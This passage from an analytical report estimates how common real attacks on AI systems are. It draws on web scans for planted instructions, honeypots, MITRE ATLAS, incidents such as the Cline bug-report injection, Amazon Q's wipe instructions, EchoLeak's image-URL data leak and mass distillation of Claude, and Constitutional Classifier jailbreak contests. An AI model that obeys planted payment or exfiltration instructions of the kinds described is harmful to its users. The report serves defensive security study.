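The two kinds of source sometimes describe the same behaviour very differently. Sewani calls hidden text that redirects users to a chosen site one of the most widely deployed patterns. Khodayari and colleagues found a very similar instruction 1,262 times, but all on one host. Forcepoint saw shared templates as a sign of organised tooling, whereas Khodayari and colleagues found extensive reuse but no evidence of coordination. People can copy a well-known phrase without a toolkit. Help Net Security reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

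Two campaigns reported in July 2026 look more like organised crime. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found attackers who had pushed their pages up the search rankings so that agents would find them. One page imitated software documentation. It told coding agents that they could fix an error only by buying a $3 licence key, and directed the payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The other imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, and contained hidden text telling agents to treat it as the authoritative site.

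Zscaler tested its own agent on the pages with 26 models. Four (15%) made the $3 payment. Two others rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but no model did so when it could compare the page with the real site. The tests show that these pages can deceive some models, but not that they have deceived any agent in real use.

Such campaigns make the average rate for the whole web much less relevant. A page near the top of the results for a common programming error may get more visits from agents than thousands of obscure pages combined. If 1,000 agents able to make payments, spread evenly across the 26 models, reached the fake documentation, about 154 would pay and the attacker would collect roughly $460. At about $3 per payment, the scheme needs a lot of traffic to be worthwhile, unless agents start paying larger sums without asking.

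### Scans from late 2026

More recent scans have not found large numbers of serious attacks. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, searched only the headers of 217 million responses, about a tenth of those in Common Crawl's September 2026 snapshot. Headers are lines that a server sends along with a page and that browsers don't display. Her employer, Signals Corps, also sells security for AI agents.

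Headers written for AI systems came from 7,959 sites, and nearly all pointed to another resource, such as a guide to the site for AI readers. Only 30 sites attempted an injection, and 22 of those were pranks. Signals Corps also read the guides of 113,457 sites and found two injection attempts. These searches are narrow and hardly comparable with the 2025 counts, but they give no sign that criminals have taken over either channel.

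Andrews also tested whether Claude models running in a coding tool would obey instructions in headers. By default they did not, but they obeyed in 7 of 9 runs when the user's request told them to follow the site's directions. An innocent choice of words by the user can therefore affect whether a model complies. The summarising task used by Khodayari and colleagues would not reveal this effect.

Andrews also found that the headers of 139 sites recorded whether the server had classified its visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of those sites had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. A server that can recognise its visitors can also show the injection only to shopping agents and give the archive a clean page, so any scan of this kind could miss it. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss such an injection.

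Scans may also give little warning of a sudden change. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals are developing tools for attacking AI agents. A web archive contains no trace of such a tool until someone uses it on a public page.

### Decoys

A honeypot is a decoy that imitates a real target, such as a server that appears to offer an AI model without a password. Nobody has an honest reason to use it, so its owner can treat almost any contact as suspicious and record what the visitor tries.

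Some website owners already plant instructions as decoys. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 of these decoys on 41 pages across 18 hosts. One is an instruction for AI systems to request a certain web address and include their model's name and the sum of 9,728 and 57,948. An ordinary crawler would not do the addition, so a request containing 67,676 almost certainly comes from an AI system that followed the instruction.

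These decoys mainly detect AI agents that visit a site, including any that hackers use to attack it. They don't detect people who attack AI systems. But their owners could measure how often real agents obey planted text, which web scans can't measure. If 5,000 agents read the page and 50 sent back the sum, the compliance rate would be 1% with whatever models and safeguards those agents use.

Catching attacks on AI systems requires a decoy that poses as a target. A company could run an agent with a fake payment card and let it browse the web, or give an AI assistant a mailbox full of invented documents. If one of those documents contained a fake API key, any attempt to use the key would alert the company. The attempt would be evidence that an attacker had stolen the key and acted on it, not just planted text on a web page.

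At 0.31 hijacks per million visits, a decoy agent browsing at random would have to read about 3.2 million pages to be hijacked once. At an assumed one cent per page in model fees, each hijack would cost about $32,000 to observe, and many hijacks would only make the agent produce nonsense. The company would do better to send the agent to places where attackers expect victims, such as search results for software errors or cryptocurrency services.

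Honeypots are decoy servers and mailboxes left exposed so that attackers come to them. They mostly attract attackers and security researchers who try every address they can find. A criminal who has spent weeks studying one bank's AI assistant has no reason to contact a decoy elsewhere, so a honeypot that records no attacks is only weak evidence that targeted attacks aren't happening.

### Attacks that never reach a public page

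The web scans searched mainly for known English phrases in text, so they would miss an instruction in another language, inside an image or in unfamiliar wording. Better software could fix much of this, but private channels are a harder problem. Common Crawl contains no private emails, workplace chats or shared documents. It also leaves out most social media, where Google says people have already observed prompt injections.

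Some of these channels may be the best routes of attack, as group chats were for the personal agent OpenClaw. Only the companies that run email, chat and agent services have logs that would show such attacks at scale.

The value of an empty scan therefore depends on the attack. If criminals were widely planting payment instructions on ordinary web pages, the 2025 and 2026 scans would probably have found many more than they did, so their results justify lowering the estimate for that attack. There is almost no reason to lower the estimate for a criminal group emailing instructions to a company's AI assistant to steal files, because a web scan cannot detect those emails.

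A crawl can miss short-lived injections even on public pages. If Common Crawl visits a page on one random day each month, it has about a 10% chance of recording a criminal's injection that is up for three days, and it is certain to record a prank that stays up all month. A snapshot containing 100 pranks and 10 short-lived criminal pages could therefore come from a month in which there were 100 of each.

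## Incident records and surveys of practitioners

A web scan can't detect an email that tricks one company's AI assistant, so outsiders usually learn of such an attack only if the victim, the developer or a researcher reports it. Two public databases collect these reports, and surveys of practitioners cover attacks they may never have made public. These sources show that several attacks from the research literature are now used in practice, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often.

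### What the public databases contain

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the knowledge base that grades techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized, also contains case studies of particular attacks. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS*, these include both attacks in the wild and demonstrations by red teams and security groups. Anyone can propose a case study, and MITRE marks each one as an incident or an exercise.

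Readers can easily miss the distinction between exercises and attacks by outsiders. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from a security training site, describes all 57 case studies in the May 2026 release as real attacks on real systems, but the guide's opening example is an exercise by Microsoft's own red team. The team copied one of the company's internal models by querying it, then used the copy to find inputs that made the original approve cloud resources it should have refused.

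MITRE (2021) launched ATLAS with 13 case studies in June 2021. The total reached 33 by September 2025 and 57 eight months later, so the pace rose from about one new case study every eleven weeks to three a month. Some of this roughly eightfold rise comes from a greater effort to collect cases, so forecasters can't treat it as an eightfold increase in attacks. Cunningham and Dotter report that 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, contributed to a project that added more than 20 case studies, and that ATLAS moved to monthly releases.

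In October 2024 MITRE started a scheme through which companies exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents, some of which are never made public. Musser and colleagues had reported in 2023 that organisations had no trusted forum for sharing what they saw. The scheme partly fills that gap, but it does little to help forecasters who are outside the scheme.

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, covers much more than security. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes harm or near harm involving an AI system. The incident numbers had reached at least 1,285 by April 2026, but many entries concern accidents or people who used AI to deceive others. For example, ATLAS's entry on deepfake phishing cites ten incidents from the database, and in all ten the criminals used the AI system as a tool rather than attacking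 it.

Requiring harm also excludes a lot of evidence. If a criminal plants an instruction on a web page and no agent obeys it, nobody has been harmed and there is probably no news article. The attempt would still give a forecaster evidence that someone was willing to try.

### Reading the evidence levels

ATLAS's July 2026 release contains 101 techniques and 77 more specific sub-techniques:

| Level | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Total | Share |
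|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realized | 45 | 23 | 68 | 38% |
| Demonstrated | 51 | 41 | 92 | 52% |
| Feasible | 5 | 13 | 18 | 10% |

The realized share looks high partly because ATLAS includes ordinary computer crime that happens to involve an AI system. MITRE assigns 17 of the 45 realized techniques, including phishing and the use of stolen accounts, only to the "Enterprise" platform and to none of its three AI platforms. These 17 techniques provide little evidence about whether attackers can or will manipulate a model.

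Among attacks on the models themselves, MITRE marks model extraction, poisoning of training data, jailbreaks and evasion by hand-made changes as realized. It marks evasion by computed changes, indirect prompt injection and poisoning of an agent's memory as only demonstrated. It puts two ways of recovering private training data at the lowest level: membership inference, which works out whether a particular record was in the data, and model inversion, which reconstructs the data from the model's answers.

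Some of the labels are wrong or out of date. Deepfake phishing is labelled "feasible", although its entry lists ten incidents, including an alleged theft of $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. The label for indirect prompt injection is harder to judge. By July 2026, Google, Forcepoint and Unit 42 had all published instructions they found planted on live web pages, but MITRE's top level requires a real-world incident, and those companies could rarely name a victim.

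Whether an attack is listed as realized also depends on which entry a reader looks up. MITRE marks prompt injection in general as realized, because attackers have typed malicious instructions directly into AI systems. A reader who read only the general entry would conclude that indirect prompt injection is realized too.

Because of these problems, the labels are more useful as a lower limit than as a measurement. An entry may still be labeled "demonstrated" only because nobody has updated it.

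### Copying Claude through 24,000 accounts

The largest published case of model extraction concerns Anthropic's model Claude. In *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks*, a February 2026 post, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it described resellers that evaded this restriction by opening new accounts whenever Anthropic closed old ones.

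The attack needed money and organisation more than new science. If each exchange cost two cents, 16 million exchanges would cost $320,000, a small sum for a company building a leading model.

Anthropic linked the accounts by comparing their internet addresses and details of their requests. Examining each account separately would have revealed much less, because the average account made only about 670 exchanges, no more than a busy programmer might make. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. MITRE cites the case and warns that such mixing makes malicious activity hard to detect and block.

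Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, so it can evidently detect campaigns much smaller than the total suggests. But a company that collected 5,000 answers through ten accounts would probably look like an ordinary customer. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders cannot check its logs. The case is good evidence that large-scale extraction happens, but it cannot be used to estimate how many smaller campaigns there are.

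### A bug report that gave away a coding tool

In early 2026 an attacker used prompt injection to take over the release process of Cline, a popular AI coding assistant. Cline's developers had set up a bot, running on Claude, to sort the bug reports that anyone can file on GitHub. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that instructions in a report's title could make the bot install software chosen by an attacker. The attacker could then tamper with stored files that the release process reused and steal the credentials for publishing new versions.

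Khan published his findings on 9 February 2026, after his private reports had gone unanswered for weeks. Cline quickly removed the bot, but one of the credentials it meant to cancel remained active. Eight days later an unknown person used it to publish a version of Cline that also installed the AI agent OpenClaw on the user's computer. The security company Snyk said this exploited the same flaw. Developers downloaded the version about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it.

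The attacker needed only a free GitHub account and a method that Khan had already worked out. People noticed the attack because an unauthorised release of a popular program is conspicuous. The theft of the credentials was harder to notice and may have happened before Khan published, since his test code was already visible in a public repository. An attacker who had kept the credentials for later, or used them to make one small change to the program's code, might have stayed hidden for months. The software installed in the attack was a legitimate program, which antivirus software would not normally block.

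Whether an attack does damage can depend on luck, as it did in an attack on Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. In July 2025 someone used a badly configured access token to insert instructions into the assistant's extension for a popular code editor, telling the AI agent to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the altered version for about six days before outside researchers alerted the company. In a security bulletin that MITRE cites, Amazon reported that a syntax error had stopped the code from running. Without that error, the attack could have destroyed data on a large number of machines.

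### Poisoned memories from ordinary companies

Some attackers are ordinary companies. In *Manipulating AI Memory for Profit* (February 2026), Microsoft described websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own AI assistant with a request already typed in. On some sites, the request also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, which could slant its advice in later conversations. Microsoft found more than 50 such requests from 31 companies in 60 days of data.

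Free tools generate these buttons, so they cost almost nothing to add. Visitors get the summary they asked for, so they have little reason to check what the assistant has stored. Microsoft's count covers the companies that tried this, but doesn't measure how many assistants changed their recommendations.

Five months later, MITRE still listed memory poisoning as "demonstrated" rather than "realized". Its definition of "realized" requires a "threat actor", and a marketing department may not seem like one. By the broader definition of an attack used here, these companies attacked their visitors' assistants.

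### What practitioners report

Surveys can uncover attacks that companies have not disclosed, provided that somebody noticed them. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed people at 28 organisations. Poisoning worried them most, and 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. An organisation without those tools can't offer much assurance that it hasn't been attacked.

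Two years later, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, by Grosse and colleagues, surveyed practitioners about their own experience. Of 139 respondents, three (2.1%) described an evasion attack and two (1.4%) described poisoning. With such small numbers, the true rate of evasion among similar practitioners could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 6%, even if everyone noticed every attack and answered honestly.

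For *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024), Grosse and colleagues searched for incidents and added those from earlier reports, but found only 32 in total. Many resulted from neglect of ordinary security and privacy practices, which suggests that attackers often did not need the methods described in machine-learning research.

Commercial surveys from 2025 give far higher figures. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* covered 600 organisations that had suffered a breach of some kind. Gartner, a research and advisory company, surveyed 302 security leaders. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, surveyed IT leaders for its *AI Threat Landscape Report*.

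| Survey | Respondents | Event | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | 139 practitioners | Evasion | 2.1% |
| Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | 139 practitioners | Poisoning | 1.4% |
| IBM, 2025 | 600 organisations with a data breach | Breach of an AI model or application | 13% |
| Gartner, 2025 | 302 security leaders | Attack through an AI application's prompt, past year | 32% |
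| HiddenLayer, 2025 | IT leaders | AI breach in 2024 | 74% |

These figures cover events that are too different to form a trend. An "AI breach" could include an employee pasting a secret into a chatbot, or malware hidden in a downloaded model file, neither of which involves fooling a model. An attack through a prompt could be a customer amusing themselves by trying to make a shop's chatbot swear. Few companies had a public chatbot to attack when Grosse and colleagues ran their 2022 survey.

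The respondents also answer for different amounts of activity. A practitioner may know about one or two projects, while a security leader answers for a whole company. If a company runs 50 independent projects, each with a 2% chance of an attack, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. It could therefore be true both that 2% of practitioners report an attack and that most companies do.

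IBM's 13% also comes only from organisations that had already suffered a breach. If one organisation in ten has a breach in a given year, 13% of those would be 1.3% of all organisations. Another 8% of IBM's respondents did not know whether anyone had compromised their AI systems, so including them could raise the 13% to as much as 21%.

The surveys are most useful to forecasters for ruling out extreme estimates. They make it hard to believe that attacks on AI systems are confined to a few famous cases. Forecasters cannot use them to estimate the rate of a particular attack, such as optimised evasion of a fraud detector, because none of the surveys included a question that specific.

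### Who publishes and who stays silent

Victims may not report an attack because doing so could embarrass the company, worry its customers or invite a lawsuit, and would mostly help other people. In HiddenLayer's survey, 45% of organisations had chosen not to report an AI security incident because they feared for their reputation. If victims notice half of all successful attacks and don't report about 45% of those, the detection probability is at most 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275. It would be lower if some victims report only to the police or a regulator.

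Researchers gain from publishing, and they can publish an attack that no criminal has tried. Public knowledge is therefore skewed towards new and clever attacks. A researcher has little to gain from writing about the thousandth phishing page with a blurred logo, even though a company's analysts see such pages every day.

Security companies benefit from making attacks seem common, but forecasters can't simply ignore them because they also have the customer data that would show how common attacks are.

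Other attacks are missing from incident records because nobody thinks of them as attacks on AI. Prosecutors treated the man with the wigs as a benefit fraudster. A broadcaster that finds a cropped boxing match online will probably record it as piracy, even if the cropping was meant to fool a copyright detector. A search of those records for "adversarial example" would find neither case. Evasion is particularly likely to be missed this way because it is usually one step in an older kind of crime that already has a name.

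Even mature reporting systems have large gaps. ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer networks, listed 182 hacking groups and 61 campaigns in October 2026, a far richer record than ATLAS has. Yet Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compared 22 major industry sources and found that 36% of ATT&CK's techniques and 85% of its sub-techniques appeared in none of them. Since these sources leave out so much ordinary hacking, a lack of reports of a particular attack on AI is weak evidence that nobody uses it.

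Cyentia also found that firms managing clients' security or responding to their incidents report two to three times as many different attack techniques as sources that rely only on automated data or public information. Incident responders can examine the victim's machines and reconstruct what happened. A survey of the firms that companies call after an AI system misbehaves might therefore reveal more than another survey of the companies themselves.

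### From demonstration to recorded use

The time between a technique's first research demonstration and its first recorded use in an attack shows roughly how long attackers take to adopt it. This figure is approximate because researchers can disagree about which demonstration came first.

| Attack | Research demonstration | Recorded real use | Gap | ATLAS level, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evading a spam filter that learns | 2004 | Before 2004 | None | Realized |
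| Jailbreaking a chatbot | 2022 | 2022 | Under a year | Realized |
| Indirect prompt injection | 2023 | 2025 | 2 years | Demonstrated |
| Poisoning an assistant's memory | 2024 | 2026 | 2 years | Demonstrated |
| Poisoning training data | 2008 | 2016 | 8 years | Realized |
| Extracting a model | 2016 | 2026 | 10 years | Realized |
| Hiding instructions in the description of an agent's tool | 2025 | None recorded | 1 year so far | Demonstrated |
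| Membership inference | 2017 | None recorded | 9 years so far | Feasible |
| Model inversion | 2015 | None recorded | 11 years so far | Feasible |
| Altering images by computing gradients | 2013 | None recorded | 13 years so far | Demonstrated |

In the two rows with no real gap, the attacks did not begin with researchers. Spammers were already disguising words when *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) analysed the contest between spammers and filters. Ordinary users began jailbreaking ChatGPT within days of its release in November 2022. In both cases, millions of people had access to the target and could see immediately whether a trick worked.

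Poisoning attacks took longer to appear in practice. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make a filter useless. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to repeat abuse, and CyberDefenders notes that Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. Elie Bursztein of Google reported that attackers tried to retrain Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018.

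The date of the first recorded model extraction attack depends on what counts as a record. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied models through commercial prediction services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models. Counting that accusation as a record would put the gap between demonstration and attack at nine years. The gap is ten years if the record starts with the much fuller accounts that Anthropic and Google published in 2026.

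*Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described indirect prompt injection. In June 2025 the security company Check Point found malware containing instructions for any AI system examining it to report the malware as harmless. The instructions failed against the models Check Point tried. An analyst who counted only successful attacks would need a later date, such as February 2026 for the Cline attack.

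Small differences in how an attack is defined can change a row completely. In April 2025 the company Invariant Labs showed that a malicious add-on for an AI agent could hide instructions in the description that the agent reads. Five months later, the security company Koi found a real malicious add-on that sent users' emails as requested but secretly copied each one to the attacker. This add-on used ordinary hidden code and gave the model no instructions, so the five months don't measure how long Invariant Labs' method took to appear in a real attack. MITRE separates the two methods and marks only hidden code as realized.

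### What the gaps can predict

The median gap for the six attacks with a recorded use is two years. That figure is misleadingly short, because it leaves out the four attacks that are still waiting. A survival estimate, the method doctors use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, counts each of these attacks up to its present age:

- Two of the ten attacks came into use within a year, leaving 80% unused.
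- The tool-description attack is only a year old and drops out of the count. Of the other seven, two came into use at two years, leaving 80% × 5/7 = 57%.
- One of the remaining five came into use at eight years, leaving 57% × 4/5 = 46%.

The share of attacks still unused first falls below half at eight years, so the median is eight years instead of two. This figure isn't reliable, because it comes from ten hand-picked attacks and would change if different ones were chosen. The calculation mainly shows how much a list of famous incidents can exaggerate the speed of attackers.

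Other features of the record make attackers look slower than they are. The first recorded use of a technique often dates from when someone first looked for it. Companies may have planted instructions in assistants' memories for months before Microsoft searched for them. The gap is also measured from a research paper, even if no target worth attacking existed yet. The first recorded use of extraction came ten years after the 2016 paper but only about three years after March 2023, when OpenAI began selling developers access to the model behind ChatGPT. Forecasters should therefore give more weight to when the target became valuable and easy to reach than to the age of the technique.

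Eight days passed between Khan's publication of the flaw in Cline and the malicious release. By then the general technique was familiar, the instructions were public and Cline was popular. A forecast for another published flaw of this kind, in a product that attackers already target, should start from days or weeks rather than years.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, had a different outcome because Microsoft repaired its servers before the public learned of the flaw in June 2025. Researchers at Aim Security found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak a company's internal data without the user clicking on anything, and they told Microsoft privately. The attack relied on a general method that MITRE describes, in which the assistant puts private data in the address of an image on the attacker's server and includes that address in its answer. The user's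 software sends the data when it fetches the image. Microsoft reported that no customers were affected.

The absence of known attacks using EchoLeak is therefore little evidence of whether criminals wanted to use it. They could not use it after publication, and anyone who had found it earlier would have had good reason to keep quiet. The absence is better evidence that private reporting and a quick central repair can prevent attacks. A forecaster could therefore lower the estimated likelihood of attacks on hosted products whose developers respond to researchers, but not on software that users have to update themselves.

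The longest gaps without a recorded attack support different conclusions. No attack using computed changes to images has been recorded in 13 years, which fits attackers' preference for cruder changes, so the gap will probably last until detectors stop those. Membership inference has gone nine years without a recorded case, but this is much weaker evidence that nobody has tried it, because its queries look like ordinary use of a model and the person whose privacy is lost would probably never find out.

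## What can be inferred when no attack has been seen

Even when no attack of a given kind has been recorded, we can put an upper limit on how common it could be if we know how many chances it had to appear. Surgeons face the same problem when a series of operations produces no complications, because the risk is still not zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives them a simple formula for how large that risk could be.

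### The rule of three

Suppose an event has the same chance p of happening in each of n trials, and the trials are independent. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

If n attempts at an attack all fail, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. After 300 failed attempts, the bound is about 1%. The 99% bound is about 4.6/n, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6. The approximation is good above about 30 trials. For ten trials, it gives a 95% bound of 30%, while the exact answer is 26%.

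The rule also applies to observation time. At a rate of r events per hour, the chance of no events in T hours is exp(−rT), which falls to 5% when r is about 3/T.

The bound is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well. The true rate could be far lower, but the bound is often too high to be reassuring. Suppose attackers will spend 10,000 hours a year on a system. To keep the expected number of successes in a year below 0.05, the rate must be below one success per 200,000 hours, and testers would need 600,000 hours without a success to show this.

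### Laplace's rule and the choice of prior

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate instead of a bound. It starts from a prior, meaning a belief held before the trials, in which every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After s events in n trials, the estimated chance of an event in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no events this is 1/(n + 2), so 300 failed attempts give 0.33%, about a third of the upper bound.

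Laplace's prior gives p an even chance of being above 50%, which makes little sense for a rare event. The choice of prior has little effect when the data contain many events, but a large effect when they contain none. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, so a doctor might expect a similar risk from the new one and be 95% sure that it is below 0.75%.

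| Starting belief | Chance that the next patient reacts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None (rule of three) | – | 1.8% |
| All risks equally likely (Laplace) | 0.59% | 1.8% |
| Jeffreys prior, another common "neutral" choice | 0.30% | 1.1% |
| Based on the old agent | 0.022% | 0.11% |

Estimates from the same 167 patients differ by a factor of 27 depending on the prior. Even the two supposedly neutral priors give estimates that differ by a factor of two. An analyst who reports a probability for an unobserved attack therefore needs to report the prior too, because the estimate may depend mostly on it.

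Assuming the highest plausible rate is not always cautious. Winkler and Smith discuss the case of Smith's newborn daughter, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. If the test's false-positive rate is set at the upper limit given by the rule of three, the chance that she had the disorder is about 2%. With a prior based on medical experts' advice, it is about 5%. The supposedly conservative false-positive rate made the illness look less likely. A security analyst could make the same mistake when a detector for a never-seen attack goes off for the first time, because assuming the highest false-alarm rate that fits the detector's history would make the alarm too easy to dismiss.

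### Three campaigns against Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's tests of Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with Claude for harmful content, are among the best-documented searches for an attack that nobody had yet found. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first test. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, offered up to $15,000 for one, and set ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively participated over two months. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

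Anthropic put the effort at more than 3,000 hours, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. The hours are estimated from usage logs and participants' reports. Sharma and colleagues' central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which puts the bound between one per 1,081 hours and one per 2,472.

The count of zero also depends on excluding one report that looked like a universal jailbreak. The attack worked because a software error let some text through after the filter had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues excluded it because the filter itself had not failed, but a real attacker would still have got the answers. Counting it would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 per 1,000 hours, because the numerator rises from 3 for no events to 4.7 for one.

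The tested prototype was also impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic then built a version that refused far less and invited the public to attack it from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of them succeeded on all eight. Anthropic judged one jailbreak universal and another borderline.

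One success in 3,700 hours is a rate of 0.27 per 1,000 hours, which is compatible with the earlier bound. But with only one event, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.007 to 1.5 per 1,000 hours. If all four people who passed the eight questions count as successes, the rate is 1.1 per 1,000 hours.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a redesigned system that checks each answer together with the question. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. They found one serious weakness, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions.

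| Campaign | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | Rate per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, private test | More than 3,000 | 0 | Below 1.0 |
| Later version, public contest, February 2025 | About 3,700 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Redesigned system, January 2026 | 1,736 | 0 | Below 1.7 |

The newest system has the weakest bound because testers spent less time on it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the system as substantially more robust, and the test results point that way, but the absence of universal jailbreaks is weak support. In comparable tests of the previous design, testers found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries. At that rate, the new system's 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 on average, and none 32% of the time. The count of serious weaknesses is a little more informative. The old design had 13, which at the same rate would mean 3.7 on average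 in 198,000 queries and a 12% chance of one or none. The campaigns were not identical, since Anthropic had changed some questions and raised the top reward to $35,000 by the time it tested the new system.

### Why hours are not independent trials

The rule of three gives every hour of testing equal weight, whether it comes from a beginner's first evening or an expert's third week, and whether 100 people work for an hour each or one person works for 100 hours. Neither assumption is realistic for jailbreaks. The finders of the four universal jailbreaks against the previous design reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The only universal jailbreak against another design took 100 hours. In the first campaign, 183 people spent a total of 3,000 hours, an average of only 16 hours each, so many may have stopped long before they could have succeeded.

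It might be better to count people who persisted than hours of effort. Suppose 20 participants in a campaign worked long enough to have a real chance, and all 20 failed. The 95% upper bound on the success rate for such people is then 14%. An attacker who could hire ten similar people would have up to a 78% chance of at least one success, which is much less reassuring than "fewer than one per 1,000 hours".

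Some hours of attack effort are more likely to produce a success than others, as the public contest shows. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, and then four people did in the last two. If participants spread their time evenly, an observer at the end of day five would have had about 2,640 hours without a success and an upper bound of 1.1 successes per 1,000 hours. The rate over the next two days was 3.8 per 1,000 hours. The later hours were more productive because people had been learning and Anthropic had announced cash prizes on the third day.

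A new attack method can suddenly make an upper bound on the success rate irrelevant. In one test described by Cunningham and colleagues, participants sent 569,000 queries to an intermediate version of the system and found no jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to every question. Taken literally, this limits the success rate to about one per 190,000 queries. Expert testers outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for the same version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute's $330 automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers took months of work to develop, but it improves the chance of success for anyone who later has the program.

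A forecaster can account for new attack methods by estimating their chance separately. Suppose attackers will spend 300 hours on a system and succeed on average once per 3,000 hours with known methods. The chance of at least one success is 9.5%. If there is also a 20% chance that someone releases a new method that almost always works, the total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.095, or about 28%. Further testing with known methods could reduce the 9.5% to almost zero, but the total would still be at least 20%.

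### How much to learn from a silent year

Red-team organisers know about nearly every successful attack because they pay for them, but public records of crime are much less complete. If n is the number of cases observed and d is the probability that an attack is detected, the upper bound becomes 3/(n × d). Suppose 1,000 companies use an AI assistant for a year and nobody records a particular attack on any of them. The upper bound is 0.3% of companies a year with perfect detection, and 3% with a detection probability of 10%.

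*Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglary. If 99% of a city's people answer a survey and none reports a burglary, burglary must be rare. The same result from 10% of the people is weaker evidence, and only partly because the sample is smaller. In a city of 100,000, 10% is still 10,000 answers, which would give a tight bound on the burglary rate if the people who answered were typical. Companies that have suffered an attack are probably less willing than others to answer a survey about attacks, so the companies that do answer are not typical.

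Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment for a single attack. Let P be the estimated chance, before looking at the record, that someone carried out the attack during the year. The record can be silent because the attack happened and went unrecorded, with probability P × (1 − d), or because it did not happen, with probability 1 − P. The estimate after a silent year is therefore

P × (1 − d) / [P × (1 − d) + (1 − P)]

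For P = 30% and d = 10%, this is 0.27/0.97, or about 28%. The middle column below uses 27.5%, the rough ceiling that HiddenLayer's survey of unreported incidents suggests.

| Estimate before | After silence, d = 10% | After silence, d = 27.5% | After silence, d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 28% | 24% | 4% |
| 80% | 78% | 74% | 29% |

When detection is poor, a year with no recorded attacks is only weak evidence that none occurred. If an active group would carry out one attack every year, and each attack had a 10% chance of being recorded, it would take about 22 years without a recorded attack to provide as much evidence that the group is inactive as one such year would at a 90% chance. This assumes that the chance of detection each year is independent of the other years. If an attack goes unnoticed because no existing tool can detect it, a second year without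 a recorded attack adds no further evidence.

A year with no recorded attacks is stronger evidence against frequent attacks than against a single attack. If each attack has a 10% chance of being recorded (d = 10%), ten independent attacks would all go unrecorded only 35% of the time. A 30% estimate for a campaign of ten attacks should therefore fall to 13% after such a year, while the same estimate for a single attack should fall only to 28%.

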